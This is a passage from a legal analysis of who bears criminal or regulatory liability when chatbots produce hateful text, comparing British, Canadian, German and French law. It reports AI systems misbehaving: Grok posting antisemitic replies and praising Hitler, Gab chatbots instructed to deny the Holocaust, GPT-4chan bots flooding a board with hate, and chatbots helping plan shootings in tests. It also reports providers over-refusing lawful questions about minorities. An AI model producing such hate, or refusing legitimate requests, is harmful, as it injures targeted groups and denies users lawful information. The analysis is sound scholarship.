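The limit on unnecessary refusals prevents a provider from passing the test by refusing everything about minorities, because the question bank has to include questions about China's ethnic groups, history and political system. But the limit protects only questions that the rules allow a model to answer. A truthful answer about how the state treats a minority may count as harming the country's image, so a provider has reason to refuse the question even though the answer contains no hatred.

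India has tried a weaker version. In March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to ensure that their AI models did not let users share unlawful content. The rules it referred to cover content that promotes enmity between religious groups "with the intent to incite violence", so applying them still requires deciding what somebody intended. It was also doubtful whether the advisory was legally binding.

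### A Turkish order against Grok's posts

A court can also act against a text after it appears, without naming a speaker. On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered that access be blocked to some of Grok's posts on X, which had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others. The prosecutor had requested the block under Turkey's internet law, citing public order.

The court needed only a text and a legal ground for blocking it. The prosecutor's office also opened a criminal investigation, which would require a suspect. In Turkey, insulting the president carries a maximum sentence of four years.

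The order shows how easily a state can block posts without deciding who the speaker is, and that it can use this freedom to protect a head of state from insults rather than a minority from hatred. The order also came after people had read the posts, and blocking a post does not stop the model from writing a similar one the next day.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* places duties on services. *The Online Safety Act*, a parliamentary briefing by Woodhouse (2026), explains that the services covered must reduce the risk that people use them for illegal activity and must have systems for removing illegal content. They must also act proactively against "priority offences", which include racially or religiously aggravated public order offences and stirring up hatred under the Public Order Act 1986. The communications regulator Ofcom enforces these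 duties, which have applied since March 2025, and can fine companies that neglect them.

The Act covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where people can come across content from other users. A chatbot that talks privately with one person fits neither category. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a chatbot is outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot and it neither searches several websites or databases for its answers nor generates pornography. The Act does cover a chatbot within a search engine because, as Bird & Bird's *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI* points out, it applies to the AI-driven parts of a search service as well as the rest.

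The government conceded that this was "uneven". Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that services remained unregulated if they drew answers only from their underlying model and had no function for sharing content. A provider could therefore have duties over a hateful leaflet if its chatbot searched the web, but none if the chatbot wrote the same leaflet from its training alone.

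In Case C, X is plainly a user-to-user service, but section 59 of the Act limits illegal content on such services to content generated by users. Under section 55, a bot can count as a user only if the service's provider does not control it. Grok does not meet that condition, because the same company runs both Grok and X. Ofcom could argue instead that Grok is a tool applied by the person who addresses it, and the Act attributes content made with such a tool to the user. Whether the Act covered a post would then depend on whether the user or the company made it, although the Act was meant to bind the service whoever speaks.

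### Whose state of mind counts

Section 59 of the Act defines illegal content as content that "amounts to" an offence, and makes clear that content generated by a bot can do so. Under section 192, a provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that all the elements of an offence are present, including the mental element, and has no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. The provider judges this from the information reasonably available to it, which depends partly on its size and on whether people or automated systems review the content.

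This is a far lower standard than a criminal court applies, and the provider does not have to find the offender. But the provider does have to consider somebody's state of mind, and the law does not recognise a bot as having one. Section 192(7) therefore requires the provider to consider the state of mind of the person who "may be assumed to control" the bot, or of the actual controller if the provider knows who that is.

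The rule works well when a political activist sets up a bot to post leaflets against a minority on someone else's social network. The network can assume that a person controls the bot and infer that person's purpose from the posts. The rule works badly when the provider controls the chatbot, because the company then has to judge whether there are reasonable grounds to infer its own criminal state of mind. If the user counts as the controller, the request is evidence of the user's state of mind in case B, but the user in case D wanted only a history of the town.

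The British law on racial hatred reduces the difficulty because it can apply when hatred is likely to be stirred up, even if nobody intended that. But a publisher who did not intend to stir up hatred has a defence if they did not know what the material contained and had no reason to suspect it was threatening, abusive or insulting. In case D, both the user and the provider might rely on that defence, and the passage might then not be illegal content.

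Critics can therefore object that the Act still depends on a person's state of mind, which it was supposed to avoid. They are right about how the Act classifies a particular text, but the objection has less force against the duty to assess risks in advance. A provider knows that some users will ask for hateful leaflets to distribute, and it can test how its model responds to such requests without knowing what any actual user was thinking.

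Parliament could also have assigned control by a fixed rule, as it did elsewhere in the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Under section 226, anyone who makes a content-generating tool available on a service counts, for certain purposes, as having control over what it generates. Applying that rule to section 192 would settle who controls Grok. It would not show that this person intended to stir up hatred, because someone can control a machine without intending each sentence it produces.

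### A chatbot offence that did not become law

In early 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to make it a crime to supply dangerous chatbots. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, argued that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so there is "no perpetrator to pursue". She cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings. One scenario concerned a synagogue.

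Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces one of her amendments. It would have punished anyone who created or supplied a chatbot that produced language promoting terrorist offences or "real world violence", threatened national security, or encouraged activity that threatened public safety. It would also have punished anyone who supplied a chatbot without assessing these risks or released one without acting on a known risk. The maximum penalty was five years in prison.

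The amendment did not mention hatred. A leaflet telling residents to drive out a minority by force might promote violence, but one that only vilified the minority probably would not. The amendment's main offence did not mention a mental element either, so on its wording it was enough that the chatbot produced the content. If one reply in a million promoted violence, a service that sent ten million replies a day would produce about ten that did, however hard the provider tried to prevent them. British courts often read a mental element into a serious offence that does not mention one. They might have done so here to protect careful providers, but then prosecutors would again have had to prove what somebody at the company knew or intended.

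The government preferred a power to extend the Online Safety Act by regulation, which the Lords accepted by 83 votes to 64 on 18 March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The Lords also backed the chatbot offences, which the House of Commons Library (2026) lists among the non-government changes.

The Commons rejected the offences, and the government instead offered a progress report by the end of the year. When the bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, Kidron complained of "process, not action", in the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Lord Hanson replied that the government shared her aim and differed only on the most effective and enforceable method. The Lords voted 121 to 115 against insisting on the offences, according to UK Parliament.

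The bill became law on 29 April without the amendments. Some commentary is misleading because it describes the March version. In its article of 11 June, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the law firm RPC still expected the Commons to consider the amendments, six weeks after the bill had become law. Osborne Clarke correctly says that the Act only lays the groundwork for chatbots in general.

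### The power in the 2026 Act

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Regulations could extend the existing duties on illegal content to standalone chatbots, let Ofcom fine their providers, and cover companies based abroad.

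For AI-generated content, the section drops the condition that a user must have generated it, which would remove the difficulty with Grok's posts. But the content must still amount to an offence, and unless the regulations also change section 192, a provider will still have to consider the state of mind of whoever controls the chatbot. The minister could make that change, because the power expressly covers the provisions on bots.

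The words about facilitating offences may be more useful against hate speech. In case B, the user commits an offence by handing out a leaflet that the chatbot helped to prepare. A duty to reduce the risk of such help would not require anyone to decide whether the leaflet was already illegal when it was only on the user's screen, or whether the provider had spoken by generating it.

It is unclear whether ministers will use the power in this way. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they present draft regulations first. On 24 November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described duties on chatbot providers to deal with illegal harms as a government plan, and noted that some chatbots remained outside the Act.

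Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, criticised the breadth of the power the day after the government published it. In *Round 2*, he explained that Parliament cannot amend such regulations, only accept or reject them in a single vote in each House. He also thought the power was wide enough in principle to create new criminal offences and proposed excluding this, but the Act contains no such exclusion. A chatbot offence could therefore conceivably return through regulations, with much less scrutiny than Kidron's amendments received, though no court has tested whether the power extends that far.

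Section 250 also affects hate speech cases, though it doesn't mention AI. Since 29 June 2026, it has made an organisation guilty of an offence if one of its senior managers commits that offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. If the head of product at a chatbot company committed an offence by telling engineers to make the model incite hatred against a minority, the company would be guilty too. The provision makes no difference in case D, where no manager committed an offence.

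### A ban on programs designed to stir up hatred

Hall had looked at the makers of such programs before the 2026 Act. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* he considered the arguments for and against banning AI tools designed to create terrorist content or stir up racial hatred. Such a ban would apply before a tool had written anything for a user.

Britain now has such an offence, but for child sexual abuse images. The 2026 Act forbids people to make, adapt, possess or supply tools that generate them, including, according to Osborne Clarke, models optimised for this purpose. Hall noted in March 2026 that the bill's ban on possessing such tools covered only child abuse images.

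The best argument for extending the ban to hatred is that the law would then examine the intent of the provider, who can have one. Suppose a man trains a model on racist propaganda, instructs it to recruit teenagers and offers it to a far-right group. What the model later writes depends partly on chance and on its users, but his purpose is evident from how he built it. Under the extended ban, the police could act before the program reached anyone, and they would not have to decide who spoke in a particular conversation. Existing law does not clearly cover him, because the British offence of possessing racially inflammatory material concerns material that someone means to publish, and a language model is a file of numbers that contains no finished text.

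But the offence would not cover most chatbots that people use, because a general-purpose model can write a hateful leaflet without anyone having designed it to. This is probably true of all four leaflet cases. If Parliament replaced "designed to" with "capable of", the offence would cover almost every language model without effective safeguards, including many that researchers download.

Even under the narrow version, a prosecutor would need evidence of purpose from system prompts, messages or advertising, because training data alone might not show it. A moderation team might train a model to write racist posts to test its filters, and its training data could look much like the propagandist's. The comparison with child abuse images also has limits. Such images are illegal in almost any context, but a hateful sentence can appear lawfully in a novel or a history book, so a program's ability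 to produce one is much weaker evidence of why somebody made the program.

### The cost to lawful requests

A duty to prevent hateful output also affects people who don't want to spread hatred. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about minorities, and 1,000 of them want hateful texts. If the provider only just meets both of the Chinese refusal thresholds, it refuses 950 of those 1,000 requests and 4,950 of the other 99,000. About five in six refusals then go to people with lawful requests. The proportion would be lower if harmless requests were easier to recognise than those in the test, but harmless and hateful requests about minorities often use the same words.

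Section 22 of Britain's Online Safety Act tries to counter this by requiring services to have "particular regard" to freedom of expression and privacy when choosing safety measures. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) notes that companies must therefore do the balancing that human rights law expects of public authorities. But companies have different incentives from public authorities. A company risks a fine if it lets too much through, while a user who is refused without good reason will usually just try another chatbot. Users can complain to Ofcom, but Woodhouse points out that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints.

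A legislator could narrow the duty by leaving out intention and describing the forbidden text precisely, for instance as text that calls for violence against a protected group. Providers could test for that without guessing at anyone's state of mind. However, a historian who asks for a typical propaganda leaflet of the 1930s and a propagandist who wants one to distribute may receive identical texts, though their purposes differ. If the law ignores purpose, the provider has to refuse both. An exception for the historian would require the provider to judge what the user intends after all.

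## Whose intent counts

A regulator can fine a provider without proving that anyone wanted a hateful text, but most hate speech convictions depend on what somebody intended or knew. If the user is the speaker, the request often shows what the user wanted. If the provider is the speaker, a prosecutor has to prove that the company had the required intent or knowledge, even though it probably never saw the request. The difficulty depends on the offence, and Canada, Britain and Germany set quite different requirements.

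### Purpose, likelihood and acceptance

Canada's offence of "wilfully" promoting hatred has the most demanding intent requirement. In 1979, an Ontario appeal court heard the case of two supporters of a French-language school who had handed out a leaflet full of abuse against French Canadians, hoping that the outrage would help the school. The court set aside their convictions and ordered a new trial, because people promote hatred wilfully only if this is their conscious purpose or if they foresee it as practically certain. Knowingly taking a risk that a text will promote hatred is therefore not enough. The Supreme Court adopted this reading in *R v Keegstra* (1990), the case of a teacher who had taught his pupils antisemitic conspiracy theories, and treated the strict requirement as one reason why the offence was compatible with freedom of expression.

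British law on racial hatred requires either intent to stir up hatred or a likelihood that the words will do so. The racial hatred provisions of the Public Order Act 1986 protect speakers better than publishers when neither intended to stir up hatred. Such speakers are guilty only if they meant their words to be threatening, abusive or insulting, or knew that they might be. Publishers must prove that they did not know the content and had no reason to suspect it, so a careless publisher can be guilty. In England and Wales, no prosecution can begin without the Attorney General's consent.

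The British offence of stirring up religious hatred is narrower than the racial hatred offence, because it requires threatening words and intent. Under *Acts intended to stir up religious hatred*, the same requirements apply to stirring up hatred on the grounds of sexual orientation. British courts regard Jews and Sikhs, but not Muslims, as ethnic groups, so the same sentence can be easier to prosecute when it attacks Jews or Sikhs than when it attacks Muslims.

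Conditional intent is generally enough under German law. A person has it when they regard a result as possible and accept it, even if they would prefer that it did not happen. Someone who seriously trusts that the result will not happen is only negligent, and section 130 does not punish negligence. For example, an editor who prints readers' letters without reading them has conditional intent if they think one may well call for a minority's expulsion and don't care, but not if they rely on a careful assistant to remove such letters.

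Parts of section 130 require more than this. Disparagement has to be malicious, and producing hateful content is an offence only if the producer means to spread it or enable someone else to. Hoven and Witting note that the Federal Court of Justice has not decided whether conditional intent is enough when someone sends content to a single recipient who may pass it on.

### The user who hands out the text

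The following table applies these requirements to the user. For case D, it assumes that the user prints the town history and hands it out without removing the call to drive out the minority.

| Offence | Case B: leaflet made to order | Case D: user noticed the call | Case D: user never read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, wilful promotion of hatred | Guilty mind present | Often absent | Absent |
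| Britain, racial hatred | Present | Enough if hatred was likely | Enough only if the user had reason to suspect it |
| Britain, religion or sexual orientation | Present | Often absent | Absent |
| Germany, disseminating hateful content | Present | Probably present | Usually absent |

In case B the prosecutor may have unusually good evidence of intent, because the chatbot user may have typed the purpose into the request. Courts normally have to infer intent from a defendant's words and known views. The Sentencing Council's *Annex A* calls Burns, a member of the white supremacist group National Action, an avowed racist. He received three years in prison for publishing racist written material and a further year for a separate offence of stirring up hatred through words or behaviour.

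Even case B has exceptions. A user might order a crude leaflet to embarrass the town's racists, much as the two Ontario defendants hoped to provoke a reaction. In Canada, that motive could lead to an acquittal. In Britain, if the minority is an ethnic one, the user could still be guilty because the leaflet was likely to stir up hatred.

The laws differ most on the user in case D who sees the call and hands out the history anyway, perhaps to avoid reprinting it. This user takes a risk without wanting the minority gone. A German court could find that the user accepted the result, while a Canadian court would need to find that the user thought it practically certain.

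If the user never read the passage, a British court would ask whether they had reason to suspect what it contained. That probably depends on the chatbot. Few people expect incitement in a town history, but someone using a chatbot that had made the news that week for racist posts would have more reason to suspect it.

### The provider as helper or offender

In case B the user publishes the leaflet, so the provider is at most a helper. Canada's Criminal Code requires a helper to act for the purpose of aiding the offence, and English law requires an intention to assist and knowledge of the essential facts. In Germany conditional intent can be enough, so a manager at the provider who thought it likely that users would distribute hateful leaflets, and accepted this, could in theory be an accessory.

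A large provider can be practically certain that somebody will use its chatbot for such a leaflet, but general knowledge about millions of customers differs from knowledge about one of them. Carmakers are equally certain that some drivers will kill people, and this does not make them accessories to homicide. German courts are also cautious about treating ordinary commercial services as aiding. A supplier who merely thinks it possible that a customer will misuse the service normally isn't aiding, unless the supplier can see that the risk is very high.

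In case D the user is not guilty, so no one at the provider can be guilty of helping them, and someone there would have to be guilty of the offence itself. A Canadian prosecutor would have to show that this person wanted the text to cause hatred or was practically certain it would, which is very unlikely for a stray sentence in a town history. A German prosecutor would have to show that an individual expected such sentences and accepted them. The British likelihood rule is easier to satisfy, but it applies to whoever published the text, which was the user.

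### How a company acquires a guilty mind

A company has no mind, so courts treat the thoughts of certain people in it as the company's. Under the older English rule, these people had to be its "directing mind and will", which usually meant its directors. This made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because the directors of a large company may never discuss matters such as how its chatbot answers.

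Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens the group of people whose intent can count against an organisation, by making it guilty of offences that its senior managers commit within their authority. The law firm Withers explains in its briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their job title. The term probably covers anyone who plays a significant role in decisions about a substantial part of the business. According to Mondaq, the prosecution does not have to show that the company authorised or even knew of the conduct. The section also applies to certain foreign companies, according to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). This matters because most large chatbot providers are not British.

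Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, warns that good compliance procedures are no defence, so even excellent filters would not protect a chatbot company. But a company with poor filters is not guilty under section 250 unless a senior manager has committed the whole offence. This is hard to prove when knowledge is spread among employees, because English courts do not combine what different people know to establish a guilty mind. For example, an engineer may know that a new prompt makes the model more aggressive, a moderator may have seen hateful replies, and a manager may approve the release without hearing from either.

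Canada's Criminal Code can make a company guilty if a senior officer knows that one of its representatives is committing an offence and does not take all reasonable steps to stop it. Representatives are people such as employees and contractors, and a chatbot presumably is not one, so the rule does not obviously apply when an executive lets a chatbot keep posting. German courts can convict only individuals, but the authorities can fine a company for an offence by one of its leaders.

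Notifying a company of hateful text can give it the knowledge it lacked when the text appeared. English law also sometimes punishes people for not dealing with a danger they created by accident. In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who woke to find that his cigarette had set fire to his mattress, but only moved to another room. German law imposes a similar duty on people who create a danger. A prosecutor could argue that a company must likewise stop its chatbot once it learns of hateful posts. Parliament has made a comparable rule for racially inflammatory programmes, under which a broadcaster who relies on ignorance must also prove that it was not reasonably practicable to remove the material.

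Notifying a company about a post does not prove every kind of intent, however. A company that then leaves the post online for a week knows what it contains, but may be slow or indifferent and not want readers to hate anyone. Knowingly leaving the post up may be enough to show conditional intent in Germany, but it is weak evidence of purpose in Canada.

### The Passau study on abuse images

The closest worked analysis of a provider's criminal liability, *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), examines who commits a crime under German law when a user generates images of child sexual abuse. Two computer scientists wrote a baseline scenario, which two public prosecutors and two legal scholars assessed separately. The computer scientists compared the answers, and differences were resolved in joint discussions.

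In the baseline, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately generates realistic abuse images. The developer used state-of-the-art safeguards in training but no longer controls the model. The group then varied eleven properties, including the model's purpose, the terms of use, the quality of moderation, and whether the provider stores or shares the results.

The user is the main offender. The individual responsible for the model may be an accessory if they at least foresaw the abuse and accepted it. Safeguards are the most important evidence on this point. A charge of aiding is unlikely to succeed if they reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, but missing or outdated safeguards may show that the individual accepted the risk.

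The safeguards have to be up to date when the user gains access, which means at download for a downloaded model and at every request for a hosted chatbot. If another company modifies the model, responsibility shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. A provider becomes guilty of storing a user's illegal images only if it learns of them and fails to act promptly. A provider that knowingly sells user histories containing such images could become a main offender.

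Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also argue that a ban in the terms of use can count against a provider, as evidence that it foresaw the risk and accepted it. The ban does show that the provider foresaw the risk, but not that it accepted the risk if it also enforces the ban, because a company that spends money on prevention has good grounds for saying it trusted its safeguards.

The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* reports that a conference on AI engineering accepted the paper after peer review. No court has tested the analysis, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending prosecution of a provider. As a warning, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had accessed abuse images. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

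Several steps of the analysis fail for hate speech. Generating an abuse image is itself an offence, so someone can be an accessory as soon as the image exists, but generating a hateful leaflet is usually an offence only if the user means to spread it. An accessory in case B therefore has to foresee both that the model will write the leaflet and that the user will distribute it. The analysis does not cover case D, because the study assumes a user who deliberately asks for illegal material and, under German law, nobody can be an accessory unless someone else intentionally commits an offence.

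A moderator who sees a realistic abuse image knows that it is almost certainly illegal, but a hateful leaflet may be meant for propaganda or for a novel. For the same reason, a provider that lets its model write such leaflets has not necessarily accepted that anyone will commit a crime. Germany can also prosecute foreigners for abuse-image offences committed abroad, but that rule does not cover incitement, a difference that would matter for a company run from California.

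The reasoning about hosted systems applies better. A provider that controls a live chatbot can learn of a problem and act on it before the next request, so its state of mind may change within a day.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Grok's antisemitic posts are a test of this that doesn't require a theory about helping users, because they appeared publicly on the chatbot's own account. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI told Grok in its public instructions not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) adds that the claims had to be substantiated. xAI made another update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

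xAI blamed the update, which had been live for 16 hours, for bringing back outdated instructions. Its staff removed instructions one by one to see which of them caused the posts, and identified three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok reinforced hate speech that was already in a thread when it should have refused to join in. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

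These experiments are good evidence of what caused the posts, but a prosecutor would have to prove what somebody foresaw. If the old instructions returned by mistake, nobody intended their effects when the update went live. The "politically incorrect" instruction was deliberate, but it permitted offensive claims if they were supported, and a person can approve that without expecting praise of Hitler. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which prompt changes had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July. The tests suggest that xAI wanted to change its chatbot's politics, which is very different from wanting racial hatred.

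An earlier incident would help the prosecution. In May 2025 Grok had brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt and promised constant monitoring and stricter control over prompt changes, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. After that, its managers could hardly deny knowing that a few lines of instructions might produce racist posts. They could still say they trusted the new controls, and a German court would then have to decide whether they had accepted the risk or had only been negligent.

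The hours after the first posts look more promising for a prosecutor. By xAI's own account, staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. If the update ran for 16 hours from 11 p.m., it ended at about 3 p.m., at least three hours after they noticed. The prosecutor would need to know who saw the posts, when that person could have switched off the replies, and why it took so long. If staff spent those hours looking for the fault, that would suggest poor judgement, but messages showing that a manager left Grok running because the posts drew attention would suggest acceptance or worse. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that it had acted to block hate speech "since being made aware of the content", so exactly when it became aware would matter a great deal.

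In Canada, the attempt to repair Grok would make it very difficult to prove that anyone wanted to promote hatred. In Britain, the prosecution could rely on the likelihood that the posts would stir up hatred, and treat xAI as the publisher. The company would then have to prove that it neither knew nor had reason to suspect what Grok was posting, which became much harder after the morning of 8 July. The French investigation of X may uncover internal records that would answer some of these questions.

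American prosecutors would mostly have no case, because hate speech is generally lawful in the United States. In Stanford CIS's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’*, the law professor Danielle Citron points to a possible exception for posts that repeatedly targeted one person, which could amount to cyberstalking. But the federal stalking offence also requires intent, for instance to harass or intimidate.

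According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3 after the episode, but Grok 4's instructions contained a similar one. This is weak evidence of what anyone foresaw before 8 July. If Grok 4 had then produced similar posts, xAI's decision to keep the permission would have been much stronger evidence that the company accepted them.

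### Bots built to be hateful

Intent is easier to find when someone designs a chatbot to be hateful. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right, produced Holocaust denial. It cites a February 2024 Wired article reporting that Gab's chatbots were instructed to deny the Holocaust. Such an instruction is strong evidence that whoever wrote or approved it intended the content. The prosecutor has to identify that person, but does not have to explain how a harmless product went wrong.

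GPT-4chan is a harder case. In 2022 the machine learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an existing language model on more than 100 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He then used the model to run bots on the same board, and they posted about 15,000 messages in a day. Kilcher knew the bots would write hateful messages, because the project's purpose was to imitate the board. He presented the project as a prank and an experiment.

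Such a design proves intent to produce hateful words, but not intent to make people hate. Under Canadian law a prankster could argue, like the two defendants in Ontario, that hatred was not the purpose, and that the board's readers needed no encouragement to hate. The German offence of making hateful content available leaves less room for that argument, because the offender need only know what the content is and accept that it will reach the public. Gab's instructions are better evidence of purpose because they specified what the chatbots should claim, whereas Kilcher's model copied whatever its training data contained.

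### Judging the program by an objective standard

American law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) would avoid the search for intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they compare AI programs to agents that act on people's behalf but have no intentions. They fear that laws requiring intent would give companies immunity when a program does the work. In their view, people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

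They propose two legal techniques. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, as the law of intentional torts does with people who know that harm is practically certain. Alternatively, where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, courts could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. For defamation, this would mean choosing training data carefully, testing, filtering, and updating the system when new problems appear. The ordinary rules would mostly still apply to human users, because they have intentions.

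Ayres and Balkin distinguish programs from people by looking at why speech laws require a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that the state had to show the defendant's own awareness of the threatening character of his messages. Otherwise, people might silence themselves for fear of breaking the law by mistake. A program has no political liberty and doesn't fear prosecution, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

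However, the company that runs the program may fear liability. If it could be liable for any careless failure, it may have its chatbot refuse lawful requests about minorities, and the people who asked lose something even though the program does not. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' rights generally provide no more protection than speakers' rights. Their reply is incomplete because their proposal would give listeners less protection for generated text than for the same text written by a human.

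Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law at the start of their essay but work out their proposal only for defamation and copyright. The ICCPR refers to "advocacy" of hatred, and a person convicted of incitement normally wanted others to hate. An engineer who tested a filter badly has not advocated hatred. Applying the proposal to hate speech would put that engineer in the same category as the author of a propaganda leaflet, and a conviction would no longer mean that the person had advocated hatred rather than been careless.

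The objection is not decisive in Britain, where a publisher who should have suspected racist content can already be guilty. Parliament removed the requirement of intent from the racial hatred offence in 1976, after prosecutors had struggled with it. But the offence still requires that somebody publish material likely to stir up hatred. A general duty of care would also cover the earlier choice of training data. Such a duty fits better with regulatory fines, or compensation for people harmed by a text, than with a prison sentence for stirring up hatred.

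By contrast, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would sometimes treat a program's conduct as intentional without treating the program as a legal person. It draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies, and proposes factors for deciding when to do this for a particular legal rule. The single hateful sentence in case D shows no persistence. A chatbot that kept steering users towards joining a racist group, whatever they asked about, would be a better candidate for this treatment, but a criminal court would still have to decide which person at the company knew about it and let it continue.

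## Whether a private reply is public enough

Most hate speech offences would not cover a chatbot reply that only one user saw, even if there were proof that someone at the company wanted it to be hateful. Legislators have mostly left private conversation alone because a remark made at home reaches few people and the police could hardly investigate it without intruding. A chatbot conversation seems similarly private, but the chatbot is a service that millions of people use.

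The answer also depends on who the speaker is. In case A, the user keeps the leaflet. If the user is the speaker, they have not yet addressed anybody, because typing a request to a program does not convey the leaflet to another person. If the provider is the speaker, it has addressed one person, the user. A law that requires only one reader could therefore apply to the provider but not to the user.

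### The rules compared

The table shows only whether the publicity element is present when the chatbot replies privately (case A) or in a public thread (case C). A prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the offence. The Australian rule is civil, so it leads to complaints and lawsuits instead of prosecutions.

| Law | What it requires | Case A | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, wilful promotion of hatred | Statements "other than in private conversation" | Probably absent | Present |
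| England and Wales, words or display | Any place, except inside a dwelling | Absent for a user at home, unclear for the provider | Present |
| England and Wales, publishing | Publication to "the public or a section of the public" | Absent | Present |
| Germany, s. 130(1) | A statement likely to reach a wider public | Usually absent | Present |
| Germany, s. 130(2) | Dissemination, or access for the public or a minor | Usually absent, unless the user is a minor | Present |
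| France, press law of 1881 | One of the listed public means | Probably absent | Present |
| France, Penal Code | Non-public incitement | Possibly present | The press law applies instead |
| Scotland, Act of 2021 | Communication "to another person" | Present if the provider is the speaker | Present |
| Australia, Racial Discrimination Act | An act "otherwise than in private" | Probably absent | Present |

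Canada's Criminal Code does not define "private conversation". In *Keegstra*, the Supreme Court said that the offence does not cover a conversation meant to be private, even if it becomes public through accident or negligence. A prosecutor could argue that this exclusion never applies to a chatbot because nobody can converse with a program. But if the program does not count as a party, the only other party to the exchange is the provider, and both the provider and the user normally treat the exchange as private. The offence of inciting hatred in a public place is even harder to apply. Under the Code, a public place is one to which the public has access as of right or by invitation. A chatbot's website is open to everyone, but other visitors cannot see what the chatbot writes for one user.

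The British exception for homes produces odd results. Under *Part III Racial Hatred*, using words or displaying written material can be an offence in private as well as in public. The exception covers someone inside a dwelling whose words reach only people in that or another dwelling. Two friends who exchange racist messages from their homes are exempt, but if one of them reads the messages on a bus, the sender needs a separate defence and must prove that there was no reason to expect this. The exception fits a user who reads the leaflet at home but not a provider, because a company running servers in a data centre is not inside a dwelling. If generating a reply counts as displaying written material, the provider would have to contest other elements of the offence. It could argue, for instance, that the reply is unlikely to stir up hatred in a user who requested the leaflet because they already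 hated the minority.

The British publishing offence has no exception for homes but requires a wider audience, namely the public or a section of it. In *R v Britton* (1967), which concerned similar words in an earlier statute, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had left racist pamphlets at an MP's house. It held that one household is not a section of the public, and a chatbot's private reply to a single user has an even smaller audience.

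Other British offences can cover a private message. In *DPP v Collins* (2006), a man had left telephone messages full of racist terms at his MP's offices, and the House of Lords found them grossly offensive under a statute on public communications networks. That offence does not depend on how many people receive the message.

Hoven and Witting explain that disseminating content under German law means giving access to a larger group whose size and membership the offender can no longer control. Passing the content to one person can be enough if the offender wants or expects that person to spread it. In its *Order of 9 November 2011, 1 BvR 461/08* (2011), however, the Federal Constitutional Court held that handing Nazi writings to one specific person was not dissemination, because nothing indicated that the writings would reach anyone else. Similarly, a remark to one listener can be enough under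 Section 130(1) if the speaker had to expect the listener to make it public.

These rules make case A riskier for a provider than it first appears, because people usually order leaflets to hand them out. The request therefore indicates that the text will spread further, and the 2011 case had no such indication. The provider's main protection is that no employee reads the request, so nobody at the company expects this particular leaflet to circulate.

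German law does not require a wider audience if the user is under 18. Section 130(2) punishes offering, giving or making hateful content available to a minor, and a private reply to a 16-year-old can satisfy that wording. The prosecution would still have to show that an individual at the provider knew this might happen and accepted it.

France also punishes incitement in private, but much less severely. Article R625-7 of its Penal Code makes non-public incitement to hatred a minor offence, with a fine of up to €1,500 for an individual. In 2013 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, held that insults on social media were not public when only a few approved contacts could read them. A reply to one user seems at least as private. If a user asks whether the minority is dangerous and the chatbot urges the user to drive it out, the provider could be liable for the lesser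 offence. The offence fits poorly if the user asked for the leaflet, because that user needed no incitement.

### Scotland's single reader

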